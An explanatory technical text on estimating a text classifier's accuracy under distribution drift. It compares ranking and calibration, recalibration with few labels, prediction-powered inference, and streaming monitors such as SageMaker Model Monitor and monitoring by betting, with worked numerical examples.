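Suppose the classifier labels four book reviews and gets three right. Measure A estimates the probability that each label is correct as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and measure B estimates 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Both give the misclassified review the lowest probability, so both have a perfect ROC AUC of 1. But averaging the probabilities to estimate accuracy gives 75% for A, which is the true accuracy, and 35% for B.

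*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives the general rule that applying a strictly increasing function to every score leaves the ROC AUC unchanged. However, the function can move the average score almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

### The best ranking and the worst estimates

In experiments with RoBERTa, Chang and colleagues found that a measure can rank examples well and still misjudge accuracy. The table compares the fine-tuned embedding distance with the combination of vocabulary, structural and semantic drift. The errors in points are calculated from the baseline errors given earlier.

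| | Categories | Years | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain ROC AUC, fine-tuned distance | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.699 |
| In-domain ROC AUC, combined drift | 0.597 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Out-of-domain ROC AUC, fine-tuned distance | 0.822 | 0.834 | 0.683 |
| Out-of-domain ROC AUC, combined drift | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.531 |
| RMSE as a share of the no-drop baseline's, fine-tuned distance | 81.9% | 236.7% | 141.9% |
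| RMSE as a share of the no-drop baseline's, combined drift | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| RMSE in points, fine-tuned distance | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| RMSE in points, combined drift | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The fine-tuned distance ranks examples far better than the combined measures do, and it ranks almost as well out of domain. Its accuracy estimates are worse than theirs on all three collections, and on two of them, assuming no drop at all would give a smaller error. Chang and colleagues call these estimates "egregiously incorrect", which seems too strong for the reviews. On product categories, the fine-tuned distance still beat the no-drop baseline. On years, its error was 236.7% of the baseline's, but that is only 1.4 points because the baseline error was tiny. The errors on MultiNLI are more serious.

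For example, the model trained on telephone conversations had an accuracy of 84.1% on fiction. The fine-tuned distance had a ROC AUC of 0.702 on this test, while the combined drift measures had 0.532, which is barely better than guessing. But the accuracy estimate from the fine-tuned distance was off by 7.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the combined measures. That estimate was either 76.9% or 91.3%, and the paper doesn't report which.

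The split between ranking and calibration also appears in newer systems. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail, a classifier that flags harmful or manipulative text sent to an AI system, had made the right decision. They trained on 12 safety datasets at a time and tested on a thirteenth. The best of the models that output probabilities, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, had an average ROC AUC of 0.781 on one guardrail, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.206.

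To calculate ECE, we group predictions by their predicted probability, take the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the ECE, but it can be smaller because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall average. With an ECE of 0.206, the estimate could be off by up to about 21 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using their method to rank decisions and choose which to set aside, but advise against reading its probabilities as estimates of accuracy.

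### Why the average goes wrong

Chang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves the embeddings so that distances keep their order within a new domain but are no longer comparable across domains. For example, a distance of 0.4 might correspond to 90% accuracy on telephone conversations and 80% on fiction. A regression fitted to the telephone data would then misjudge accuracy on fiction, even if distance ranked the fiction examples perfectly.

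*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) provides some support for this. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's embeddings of different datasets form separate clusters. Fine-tuning splits the training dataset's cluster into one per label, and texts from other datasets tend to land between these clusters. Distances then separate the datasets less well. Uppaal and colleagues used distances to tell IMDB film reviews from the short film reviews in another dataset, SST-2. With a cutoff that accepted 95% of the IMDB reviews, 0.4% of the SST-2 reviews were also accepted before fine-tuning and 62% afterwards.

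These clusters may also explain why the fine-tuned distance ranks examples so well. In the earlier example with training texts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a new text halfway between the two groups had a mean cosine distance of 0.29, compared with 0.5 for a text inside one of the groups. If the groups are positive and negative reviews, the texts with small distances are the ones the classifier can't clearly assign to either group. The regression can learn that mistakes are more common at small distances. In that case the fine-tuned distance would mostly reflect the model's uncertainty about the label, and only indirectly how unfamiliar the text is.

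Chang and colleagues did not test their explanation. A direct test would label a few hundred texts in each domain and plot the model's success rate against the fine-tuned distance. If they are right, the curves should slope the same way in every domain but lie at different heights. Repeating this on copies of the model saved during fine-tuning would show whether the gaps between the curves grow as training proceeds. Their result on product categories fits the explanation poorly, because the distance before fine-tuning gave worse estimates (93.6% of the baseline error) than the distance after it (81.9%).

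Part of the problem may be that a good ranker needs a steep regression curve. If a measure's values for right and wrong predictions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, a ROC AUC of 0.82 implies that the log-odds of a correct label change by about 1.3 for each standard deviation of the measure, while a ROC AUC of 0.60 implies a change of about 0.36. Suppose the measure then shifts by half a standard deviation in a new domain for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as longer sentences. For a text that started at 88%, the steep curve lowers the predicted chance of a correct label to 79%, and the shallow curve lowers it to 86%. A weak ranker therefore stays close to the no-drop prediction, which was already a good guess in these experiments.

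The average can be too high or too low. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier that detects several kinds of harmful text. On data from outside its training domain, the probabilities it gave to truly harmful texts in three categories fell to about a quarter of their usual level. The ranking stayed largely intact, although it was weak for texts about crime. This classifier predicts whether a text is harmful, but a correctness predictor's probabilities could fall in the same way, which would make accuracy look much worse than it is.

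### Why a weak ranker can get the average right

The error in an accuracy estimate is the average of the errors on single examples:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − correctᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i, and correctᵢ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the classifier gets 850 of 1,000 reviews right and a measure gives every review a probability of 0.85. The measure can't rank the reviews because they all have the same probability. It is 0.15 too low on each of the 850 correct labels and 0.85 too high on each of the 150 wrong ones. Each set of errors adds up to 127.5, so the two cancel and the accuracy estimate is exactly right.

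On MultiNLI, vocabulary drift had an out-of-domain ROC AUC of 0.500, the same as guessing, yet it reduced the baseline error to 81.5%, slightly better than a constant correction of 1.83 points would have done. It probably lowered most of the estimates by a small, useful amount without distinguishing easy sentence pairs from hard ones.

How much overconfidence and underconfidence cancel depends on the mix of texts. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) tested the 2023 language model LLaMA-65B on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model's ECE was lower on all subjects combined than on most individual subjects, because overconfidence in some cancelled underconfidence in others. If a model's confidence is 10 points too high on mathematics and 10 points too low on history, its average confidence will match its accuracy on an even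 mix of the two. If mathematics grows to 80% of the questions, its average confidence will be 6 points too high.

Errors also cancel out only over many examples. Kivimäki (2025) warns that estimators which do well on whole datasets may do worse in monitoring because their estimates vary so much.

### Can a few new labels repair the average?

On familiar data, a predictor can both rank examples well and give an accurate average. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of three safety classifiers to predict when the safety classifiers' verdicts were wrong. On held-out data, the ROC AUC, which measures ranking, was at least 0.936, and the expected calibration error was at most 0.014. As long as such a predictor is calibrated to the current traffic, its average prediction estimates the error rate. *Confidence-based Estimators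 for Predictive Performance* similarly proves that, under certain assumptions, a model's average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy and approaches the true value as the data grows.

Recalibration tries to restore this after a shift. An increasing function preserves the order of the examples, so it can correct the average without changing the ranking. For measure B above, adding 1.8 to the log-odds turns 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.86, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.60, which average 75%. Platt scaling can make this correction because it multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a number, so it can't move a probability across 0.5 and can't correct B's average.

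Choosing the right correction requires labels from the new domain, or an assumption that replaces them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves this with two hypothetical domains with identical unlabelled data. The model is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method that doesn't use labels must give the same estimate for both, so it is off by at least 25 points in one of them.

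Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had enough labels to recalibrate well. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of which MMLU questions eight language models had answered correctly, then used it to predict correctness on TriviaQA. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, but its ECE was more than four times as high. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled answers, removed most of the gap. The table compares this result with two studies that used far fewer labels.

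| Study | Predictions to recalibrate | New labels | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Correctness predictor on TriviaQA | about 700 | 0.105 | 0.031 |
| *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* | Eight small language models judging answers | 16 | 0.393 | 0.254 |
| Li and colleagues | PaLM2-Large on sentence pairs | 20 | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Li and colleagues | PaLM2-Large on MMLU | 20 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
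| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-65B on MMLU | 20 | 0.109 | 0.120 |

Sixteen labels reduced a very large error, while 20 labels made smaller errors worse. This is what we would expect if a correction fitted to so few examples adds a lot of noise. Even the improvement from 0.393 to 0.254 owes little to the new labels, because temperature scaling fitted only on the old domain had already reduced the ECE to 0.281. (Each test set had only 24 examples, so chance alone probably accounts for a good part of what remains.)

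Li and colleagues did better without any new labels. They trained a separate model on 20,000 mixtures of labelled domains to compute a correction from 20 unlabelled examples. It reduced the three ECEs to 0.045, 0.053 and 0.074. The method assumes that new data resemble the training mixtures, so this result doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. To train this model, the shop would need labelled reviews from many departments, as it would for a regression over whole datasets.

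### Combining labels with a good ranker

If the shop has a random sample of labelled book reviews, it can also measure accuracy directly. At an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 16 labels, 3.2 with 100 and 1.2 with 700. Sixteen labels therefore give a much worse estimate than the no-drop baseline did in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

Prediction-powered inference combines the labels with the predictions. In its simplest form, it takes the average prediction on the unlabelled data and adds the average error found on the labelled sample. Suppose the predictions average 77% on 10,000 unlabelled book reviews and 76% on 100 labelled ones, of which the classifier got 86 right. The correction is 10 points, so the estimate is 87%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the result is unbiased even when the predictions are biased. A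 general version multiplies the predictions by a weight λ to reduce the influence of poor ones.

A good ranking helps the accuracy estimate here, because the gain depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with correctness. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that chooses λ from the data. For normally distributed data with n labels, this version beats the labels alone only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). With 88% accuracy and the same normal distributions as before, a ROC AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, and a ROC AUC of 0.60 to about 0.12. Roughly, the better ranker would start to help at about 9 labels and the weaker one at about 76. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) also found that the method can do worse than the labels alone when labels are scarce.

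Even the measure that ranks examples well would help only slightly. With 100 labels, a correlation of 0.39 would lower the standard error from 3.2 points to about 3.0 at best.

### Matching the measure to the decision

If the shop wants a person to check doubtful reviews, only the order of the reviews matters, and the fine-tuned distance is the better choice. Under the same assumptions, checking the most doubtful 10% of reviews would catch about 40% of the classifier's mistakes with a ROC AUC of 0.82 and about 17% with 0.60, compared with 10% if the reviews were picked at random. The combined drift measures would save little work here, although they ranked examples better than the other model-agnostic measures that Chang and colleagues tried.

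Holding back uncertain decisions also relies on the ranking, but the shop has to choose a cutoff. In tests by Faulkner and colleagues, the best predictors could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of guardrail decisions at a 15% error rate. Finding the right cutoff required labels from the test data, because a predicted probability of 0.85 did not reliably mean 85% accuracy.

If the shop wants to know whether accuracy has fallen below a threshold such as 85%, it needs the average. Without labels from the new domain, the combined drift measures are the safer choice. Chang and colleagues recommend them for this purpose, and also when a model's internals are unavailable or the same drift values must be used for several models. With labels for a hundred or more randomly chosen examples, the shop could estimate accuracy from those and use the fine-tuned distance to make the estimate slightly more precise.

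## How are single examples monitored as they arrive?

If the shop checks its book reviews once a month, a problem that starts on the second day can affect thousands of reviews before anyone notices. To notice sooner, it can score each review as it arrives. Engineers often use drift measures this way, although Chang and colleagues point out that nobody had validated the existing measures as predictors of performance on single examples. A monitor of this kind has six steps:

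1. Before deployment, calculate reference statistics from the training data and store them. These might be word frequencies for vocabulary drift, or the mean vector for embedding distance.
2. When a request arrives, calculate its drift score and save it with the input and the model's output.
3. If the score is above a threshold, flag the request for a person to check.
4. Use a regression fitted to labelled data to convert the score into a probability that the model is right, and average these probabilities over the most recent requests. This moving average estimates current accuracy.
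5. Raise an alarm if the moving average, or another statistic calculated from the stream, crosses a limit.
6. After an alarm, label a sample of recent requests to measure accuracy directly, then decide whether to retrain the model.

### Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial monitoring system for SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running machine-learning models. The system covers most of these steps. It saves each request and response and uploads them to storage in hourly folders. An analysis job runs every hour, with a random delay of up to 20 minutes so that customers' jobs don't all start at once. Saving the data changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. Customers can attach an identifier to each request so that the monitor can match the request with a label that arrives later.

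To calculate averages without rereading old requests, the monitor can store only the count and sum of each hour's values, then combine these for any longer period. Suppose 400 reviews arrive in one hour and their predicted probabilities of a correct label add up to 360. In the next hour, 100 reviews arrive and the sum is 82. Estimated accuracy over the two hours is (360 + 82) / 500 = 88.4%. Averaging the two hourly figures, 90% and 82%, would wrongly give 86%.

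For text, Nigenda and colleagues calculate the mean cosine similarity between each input's BERT embedding and those of the stored training texts. They average the results over the monitoring window and send an alert if the average is below a threshold. AWS's guide to the method instead compares each sentence's similarity with the threshold, so it flags single examples. The guide monitors a classifier that decides whether English sentences are grammatical, and it sets the threshold at 0.5. Three test sentences, including "Thanks so much for driving me home", scored between 0.35 and 0.38, so the monitor flagged them all. The classifier may well have labelled these ordinary sentences correctly, but AWS did not check.

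Customers who want to monitor text need to supply their own analysis software, because the built-in analysis handles only tables of data. Nigenda and colleagues report that only one in three customers chose to supply their own.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to its *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS now offers open-source replacements with separate alarms for inputs and accuracy. By default, one of them sends an alert when more than 30% of the input features have drifted. Another checks accuracy when labels arrive and sends an alert if it is below 80%.

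### What does a threshold catch?

A threshold such as 0.5 is hard to interpret without in-domain scores for comparison. The shop could score held-out electronics reviews and set the threshold at the drift score that only 5% of them exceed. The monitor would then flag about 5% of new reviews as long as the inputs did not drift.

How useful the flags are depends on how many of them are errors. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of 10,000 requests wrong, and a threshold catches half of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct answers:

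- flagged errors: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500
- flagged correct answers: 9,000 × 0.2 = 1,800
- all flags: 500 + 1,800 = 2,300

Only 22% of the flagged requests are errors. Reviewers would find errors more than twice as often as in a random sample, but they would have to check 23% of all requests to find half of the errors. If the classifier got 2% of requests wrong, the same threshold would flag 2,060 requests, and 5% of those would be errors.

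Under the equal-spread normal distributions assumed earlier, this threshold requires a ROC AUC of about 0.72. With a ROC AUC of 0.60, roughly that of the combined drift measures, catching half of the errors would require flagging about 3,740 examples, 13% of which would be errors.

### How long should the window be?

A short window responds quickly to a fall in accuracy, but its average varies more by chance. Suppose the shop knows for each request whether the model was right, and raises an alarm when the window's average accuracy falls below 87%. If accuracy suddenly drops from 90% to 84%, the average typically crosses 87% when half of the requests in the window came after the drop.

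| Requests in the window | Standard error of the average at 90% accuracy | Typical delay after the drop | Chance of a false alarm at one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 50 requests | 16% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 200 requests | 2.3% |
| 1,600 | 0.75 points | 800 requests | 0.003% |

Quadrupling the window halves the noise but also quadruples the delay. To detect a drop of only 2 points, the shop would have to move the limit closer to 90%, which would require a much longer window to avoid constant false alarms.

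A moving average of predicted probabilities is much smoother. When the ROC AUC is 0.60 and the accuracy is 90%, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so an average of 100 predictions varies by only about 0.3 points. The average can still be several points too high or too low if the regression doesn't fit the new domain, and a longer window doesn't correct this.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports detection delays for a monitor applied to classifiers of harmful text. In 694 of 800 test cases, the monitor detected the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A 100-step window had a shorter average delay than the other window length tested (39.7 steps versus 45.6) but produced slightly more false alarms.

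### Why do repeated checks cause false alarms?

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If the shop runs the test every hour on new data, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Over a week it is more than 99.9%. If each hourly test instead uses all the data so far, the tests overlap, so the chance grows more slowly, but it still keeps growing.

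One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned checks. With hourly checks for a year, each check would have a 0.0006% chance of a false alarm. But a drop would then need to be about 2.7 times as large for any one check to have an even chance of detecting it, and the shop would have to decide in advance when to stop monitoring.

With enough data, a significance test will detect even a trivial difference, so Nigenda and colleagues' tests for tabular data check whether the difference exceeds a tolerance that the user sets. This prevents alarms about tiny changes, but repeated checks still increase the chance of a false alarm.

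The alarm threshold can also be set using whole streams. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a monitor that averages the last 10, 20 or 30 scored turns of a conversation. The paper uses the most sensitive threshold that triggers an alarm at any point in no more than a set share of unchanged streams, which is 5% in one of its studies.

It can be hard to find an unchanged stream to set the threshold on. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two real streams in their natural order. The alarms were meant to reveal label shift or concept drift, but the streams already had other kinds of drift. Setting the thresholds on data in its natural order removed the false alarms, but the monitor then missed almost all the errors the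 experiment had added on purpose.

Sequential tests are designed to account for repeated checks, so a user can look at the result after every request. Some limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Others limit how often false alarms occur on average, which may suit a monitor that has to run for years.

### Monitoring by betting

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test that needs no labels. An algorithm makes imaginary bets that the data has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the money doesn't grow on average, and a starting stake of $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often anyone checks. If the data has changed and the algorithm has learned how it changed, the money grows quickly.

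At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. It uses past observations to estimate when a change might have happened, and trains a classifier to tell the observations before that point from those after it.
2. It uses the classifier to give the next observation a score between 0 and 1, which is higher if the observation looks like those after the change.
3. It subtracts the classifier's average score on a separate calibration set, collected before monitoring began. The result is the return, r.
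4. It updates the total, M, and raises an alarm if M reaches a chosen limit.

The update is:

M_new = (1 + M_old)(1 + λr)

The 1 added to M_old represents a new dollar to bet at every step. Without it, the original dollar might have shrunk to almost nothing by the time a change occurred. Zhou and colleagues set λ, which controls the size of the bets, to 0.5.

Suppose the limit is 1,000. If every return is zero, the total grows by 1 at each step and reaches the limit after 1,000 steps. If new observations always score 0.6 above the calibration average, each step multiplies the money by 1.3, and the total passes the limit after 21 steps. If they score only 0.2 above the average, it takes 48 steps. Real delays are longer because the classifier first has to learn what has changed.

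With fair bets, a limit of 1,000 means the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. A shop that gets 1,000 reviews a day could therefore have a false alarm as often as once a day on average, so it might prefer a limit of 30,000. The guarantee is approximate because the average score on the calibration set is an estimate. In simulations, a calibration set of 30 examples was enough, but with 10 examples, false alarms came too early when the target was 10,000 observations.

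Zhou and colleagues compared monitors that learn what to measure with monitors that use a fixed measure. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor that was given the true difference between the embeddings before and after the change detected it fastest. A monitor that used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews was only slightly slower. A monitor set to detect text about ambiance from the start was surprisingly slow, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding words that match the direction of a change in embedding space.

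The language-model monitor was second fastest in two tests on bird photographs, behind a monitor that combined it with an embedding-based one. Running it cost a median of $2.26 per stream of restaurant reviews. In the restaurant and bird experiments, Zhou and colleagues also ran the monitors that don't use a language model on 100 unchanged streams, and the false-alarm guarantee held. They argue that the same guarantee covers the language-model monitors, because the language model only chooses the features.

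The method also assumes that observations are independent and follow one fixed distribution until the change. If a shop's reviews differ between weekdays and weekends, the monitor could learn this difference and raise an alarm.

### Adding a few human labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor the error rate itself. At each step in their experiments, a person labels one input, and a second model labels the same input and 15 others. Prediction-powered inference then gives the estimated error rate of the monitored model, with η as the weight on the second model's labels:

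error = H + η(A − B)

H is the error rate according to the human labels. According to the second model's labels, the error rate is B on the same inputs and A on the other inputs. If H is 15%, B is 12% and A is 14% after 500 steps, the estimate with η = 1 is 17%. Zhang and colleagues choose η from the data of the previous 60 steps.

The monitor then calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. If the upper bound is 11% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the lower bound must exceed 16%. An estimated error rate of 17% with a lower bound of 14% would not trigger an alarm. The lower bound is designed to hold at all steps simultaneously, so frequent checks don't raise the chance of a false alarm above the chosen level. Zhang and colleagues usually set that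 level at 25%.

The method was tested on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model from 2024, as it answered questions from five benchmarks. Harder questions were added from step 200 onward, and the average error rate exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The table shows when the alarm came for each model used to supply the extra labels.

| Source of the extra labels | Average step of the alarm | Delay after step 280 |
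|---|---|---|
| None (human labels only) | about 530 | about 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

The best labelling model cut the delay by about a third, and the weakest by less than a tenth. Since each step covers 16 inputs, even the shortest delay was about 2,700 inputs. In runs where the error rate stayed within the tolerance, the share with a false alarm remained below the 15% target.

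A test on images with increasing noise also included a monitor that used no labels from the stream. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only human labels raised one at about step 800. The monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test.

Because the method averages errors since monitoring began, a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% and the tolerance is 5 points. The overall average takes another 200 steps to reach 15% if the jump happens at step 200, but another 2,000 if it happens at step 2,000. Restarting the monitor regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

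### Did the inputs change, or did accuracy fall?

An alarm about the inputs doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) attributes the many false alarms of input monitors to their assumption that any change in the inputs will affect performance. The methods described here raise alarms for different reasons:

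| Monitor | What triggers the alarm | Labels from the stream | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Monitor's text method | Low average similarity to the training texts | None | None |
| Monitoring by betting | Strong evidence that the data has changed | None | Average time to a false alarm |
| Prediction-powered risk monitoring | Strong evidence that the average error rate exceeds a limit | One per step in the experiments | Chance of ever raising one |

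In a hospital test, Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes, along with the edits that clinicians made to the drafts. The monitors detected a known software update from February 2026. In one stream, the share of notes with edits that removed unnecessary content fell from 91% to 68%. Many rheumatologists reported that the update had improved the notes, so a rule that automatically undid the update after an alarm would have been a mistake.

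The opposite can also happen, since concept drift can lower accuracy without setting off an input alarm.

Monitoring the classifier's margins is a compromise between watching inputs and measuring accuracy. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary between two labels, so many small margins suggest that the model is less sure of its answers. In *We're Not in Kansas Anymore*, Dredze, Oates and Piatko (2010) compared the margins of recent examples with those of earlier ones using the A-distance, which PAD approximates, and needed no labels from the stream. UMBC ebiquity's *Detecting Domain Shift* (2010) describes one intended use, a film-review classifier that starts to receive book reviews. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* reports that this approach raises fewer false alarms but still reacts to changes far from the boundary, which matter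 less to the labels.

Do, Gaspers and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Temporal Performance Drop of Deployed Production Spoken Language Understanding Models*, trained a regression to estimate how much a deployed model's performance had fallen, so that developers could decide whether to retrain it. Nigenda and colleagues found in a simulation that retraining in response to errors balanced cost and accuracy better than retraining on a fixed schedule. Their simulated system could measure its errors, but a real one would need labels to do so.

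Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023) note that drift detection takes longer when it relies on human annotation, so an alarm based on inputs can be useful if it comes first. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* counts a signal as an early warning only if its alarm comes before the accuracy alarm in the same conversation, its false-alarm rate stays within the limit, and it works across several models.

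After an input alarm, the shop needs labels to find out whether accuracy has fallen. It shouldn't label only the flagged requests, because the classifier may do worse on them than it does overall. In the example with 2,300 flags, it was right on 78.3% of the flagged requests, 93.5% of the others, and 90% of all requests. The shop could label 100 requests from each group and weight the results by group size, which would give 0.23 × 78.3 + 0.77 × 93.5 = 90%. The standard error would be about 2.1 points, the same as for 200 requests chosen at random, but the shop would have about 28 errors to examine for the cause instead of 20.

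## When does a drift-based estimate mislead?

A drift-based estimate can mislead because drift in the inputs doesn't show how the new data should be labeled. Suppose a classifier runs on 1,000 unlabeled book reviews. It labels 200 lukewarm three-star reviews positive and is right on 760 of the other 800. Its accuracy is 96% if the books department counts lukewarm reviews as positive and 76% if it counts them as negative. The texts are the same in both cases, so any drift measure has the same value in both, and any regression on drift gives the same accuracy estimate. An estimate of 86% would be 10 points off either way, and any other estimate would be further off in one of the two cases.

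In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg and colleagues prove that knowing the labelled training distribution and the distribution of the new inputs perfectly is not always enough to determine accuracy on the new data. A method that has to work for any classifier can determine it only if this knowledge, together with our assumptions, leaves a single possible P(y|x) for that data.

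When two versions of P(y|x) are still possible, the proof constructs a classifier for which the method fails. The classifier answers "negative" wherever the first version makes "positive" more likely than the second does, and "positive" wherever the first makes it less likely. It therefore makes more errors under the first version than under the second, but we can't tell from the unlabelled data which version is true. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best classifier for the new domain, because both require knowing P(y|x).

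A particular classifier can be unaffected by this problem by chance. For example, if the shop's classifier labeled half of the lukewarm reviews positive and half negative, its accuracy would be 86% under either rule.

Either of two familiar assumptions is enough to determine P(y|x). One is covariate shift, if every kind of new input also occurs in the training data. The other is label shift, if the input distributions for different labels differ enough to work out the new label proportions. Garg and colleagues also give a weaker form of the first assumption, in which only a summary of each text has to meet these conditions, as long as the summary contains everything relevant to the label. For example, a summary that leaves out ISBNs could make book reviews comparable with electronics reviews.

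*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that collecting more unlabelled text gives a more precise estimate of the input distribution but can't reveal which labelling rule produced the data. The shop still has to justify its assumption from what it knows about the departments, or test it with labels.

### Drift that has nothing to do with the task

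An estimate can also fail when the labelling rule stays the same, because two domains may differ in ways that don't affect the task. Elsahar and Gallé tested an extreme case by repeating their experiment on each sentiment shift with one tag at the start of every source review and a different tag at the start of every target review. The tags are unrelated to sentiment, but they make the two datasets trivial to tell apart. The errors below are in percentage points.

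| Basis of the prediction | MAE without tags | MAE with tags | Largest error with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop (baseline) | 5.20 | 4.35 | 10.79 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 4.35 | 10.79 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 4.60 | 10.77 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 2.88 | 3.63 | 9.56 |
| Fall in confidence | 2.85 | 2.88 | 5.50 |
| Fall in calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 2.81 | 5.48 |

With the tags, PAD was 1 for every pair of domains. When all the points have the same drift, there is no slope to fit and the best available prediction is the mean drop, which is why PAD's errors match the baseline's exactly.

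The error of calibrated confidence, which Elsahar and Gallé rescaled on source data, was hardly any higher in the tagged experiment. But the baseline error was lower there, so the error of calibrated confidence rose from 51% of the baseline error to 65%.

The result for PAD* surprised Elsahar and Gallé, since a task model should learn to discard a useless tag. The tags pushed PAD* close to 1 in models with a depth of two, while deeper models were less sensitive. Elsahar and Gallé suggest that the higher layers learn to ignore the tag. But the error of 4.60 appears to come from the models that did best at the task, so choosing an accurate model did not prevent it. Training also doesn't directly teach a model to ignore the target tag, because that tag never occurs in the training data. Current models are far deeper than these LSTMs, so the tags may affect PAD* less, but the experiment can't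 establish that.

A second drift measure can reveal this kind of failure. Suppose a book review has 20 content words with an average penalty of 7 nats, and an unseen tag adds one more word with a penalty of 13.9. The review's vocabulary drift rises only from 7 to 7.3. In the regression from the earlier example, with log-odds of 4 − 0.25v, that lowers the predicted accuracy by 0.7 points. If PAD jumps to 1 while vocabulary drift barely moves, the shop should check which features the domain classifier uses. It can then remove suspicious ones, such as page templates or ISBNs, and recalculate PAD.

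### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

Sometimes accuracy falls because of something the drift measure can't detect. Lin and colleagues call the resulting error in the estimate omitted-variable bias, whether the information is missing from the text or only from the model's representation of it.

They study an estimate that combines two methods. One part predicts the loss on each new text from its representation. The other part measures how far these predictions miss on labelled source texts, with more weight on texts that resemble the new ones, and adds the average miss as a correction. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust, because it is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. But both depend on the same representation, so a variable missing from it can spoil both. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error:

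|estimated loss − true loss| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

- **σ** is the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation.
- **ν** is the root mean square of the weights. It is 1 if the two datasets look the same, and it grows with visible drift.
- **C_Y** reflects how much the omitted variables would improve the predictions of loss. Its square is the share of the remaining variation that they explain.
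- **C_D** reflects how much they would change the weights. Its square is the proportional rise in the mean squared weight if we included them.
- **ρ** reflects how closely these two effects go together. A variable that differs between the domains but has no bearing on the loss causes no bias.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. Suppose σ is 0.28 and ν is 1.2. If the omitted variables explain 9% of the remaining variation (C_Y = 0.3), raise the mean squared weight by 25% (C_D = 0.5), and have perfectly matched effects (ρ = 1), the bound is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.28 × 1.2 ≈ 0.05, so the estimated accuracy could be as much as 5 percentage points too high.

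The user can determine σ and ν from the data but has to assume values for the other three numbers. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features and measuring how much they would have mattered. This gives a sense of scale, but unrecorded variables may matter more than the ones the user can hide.

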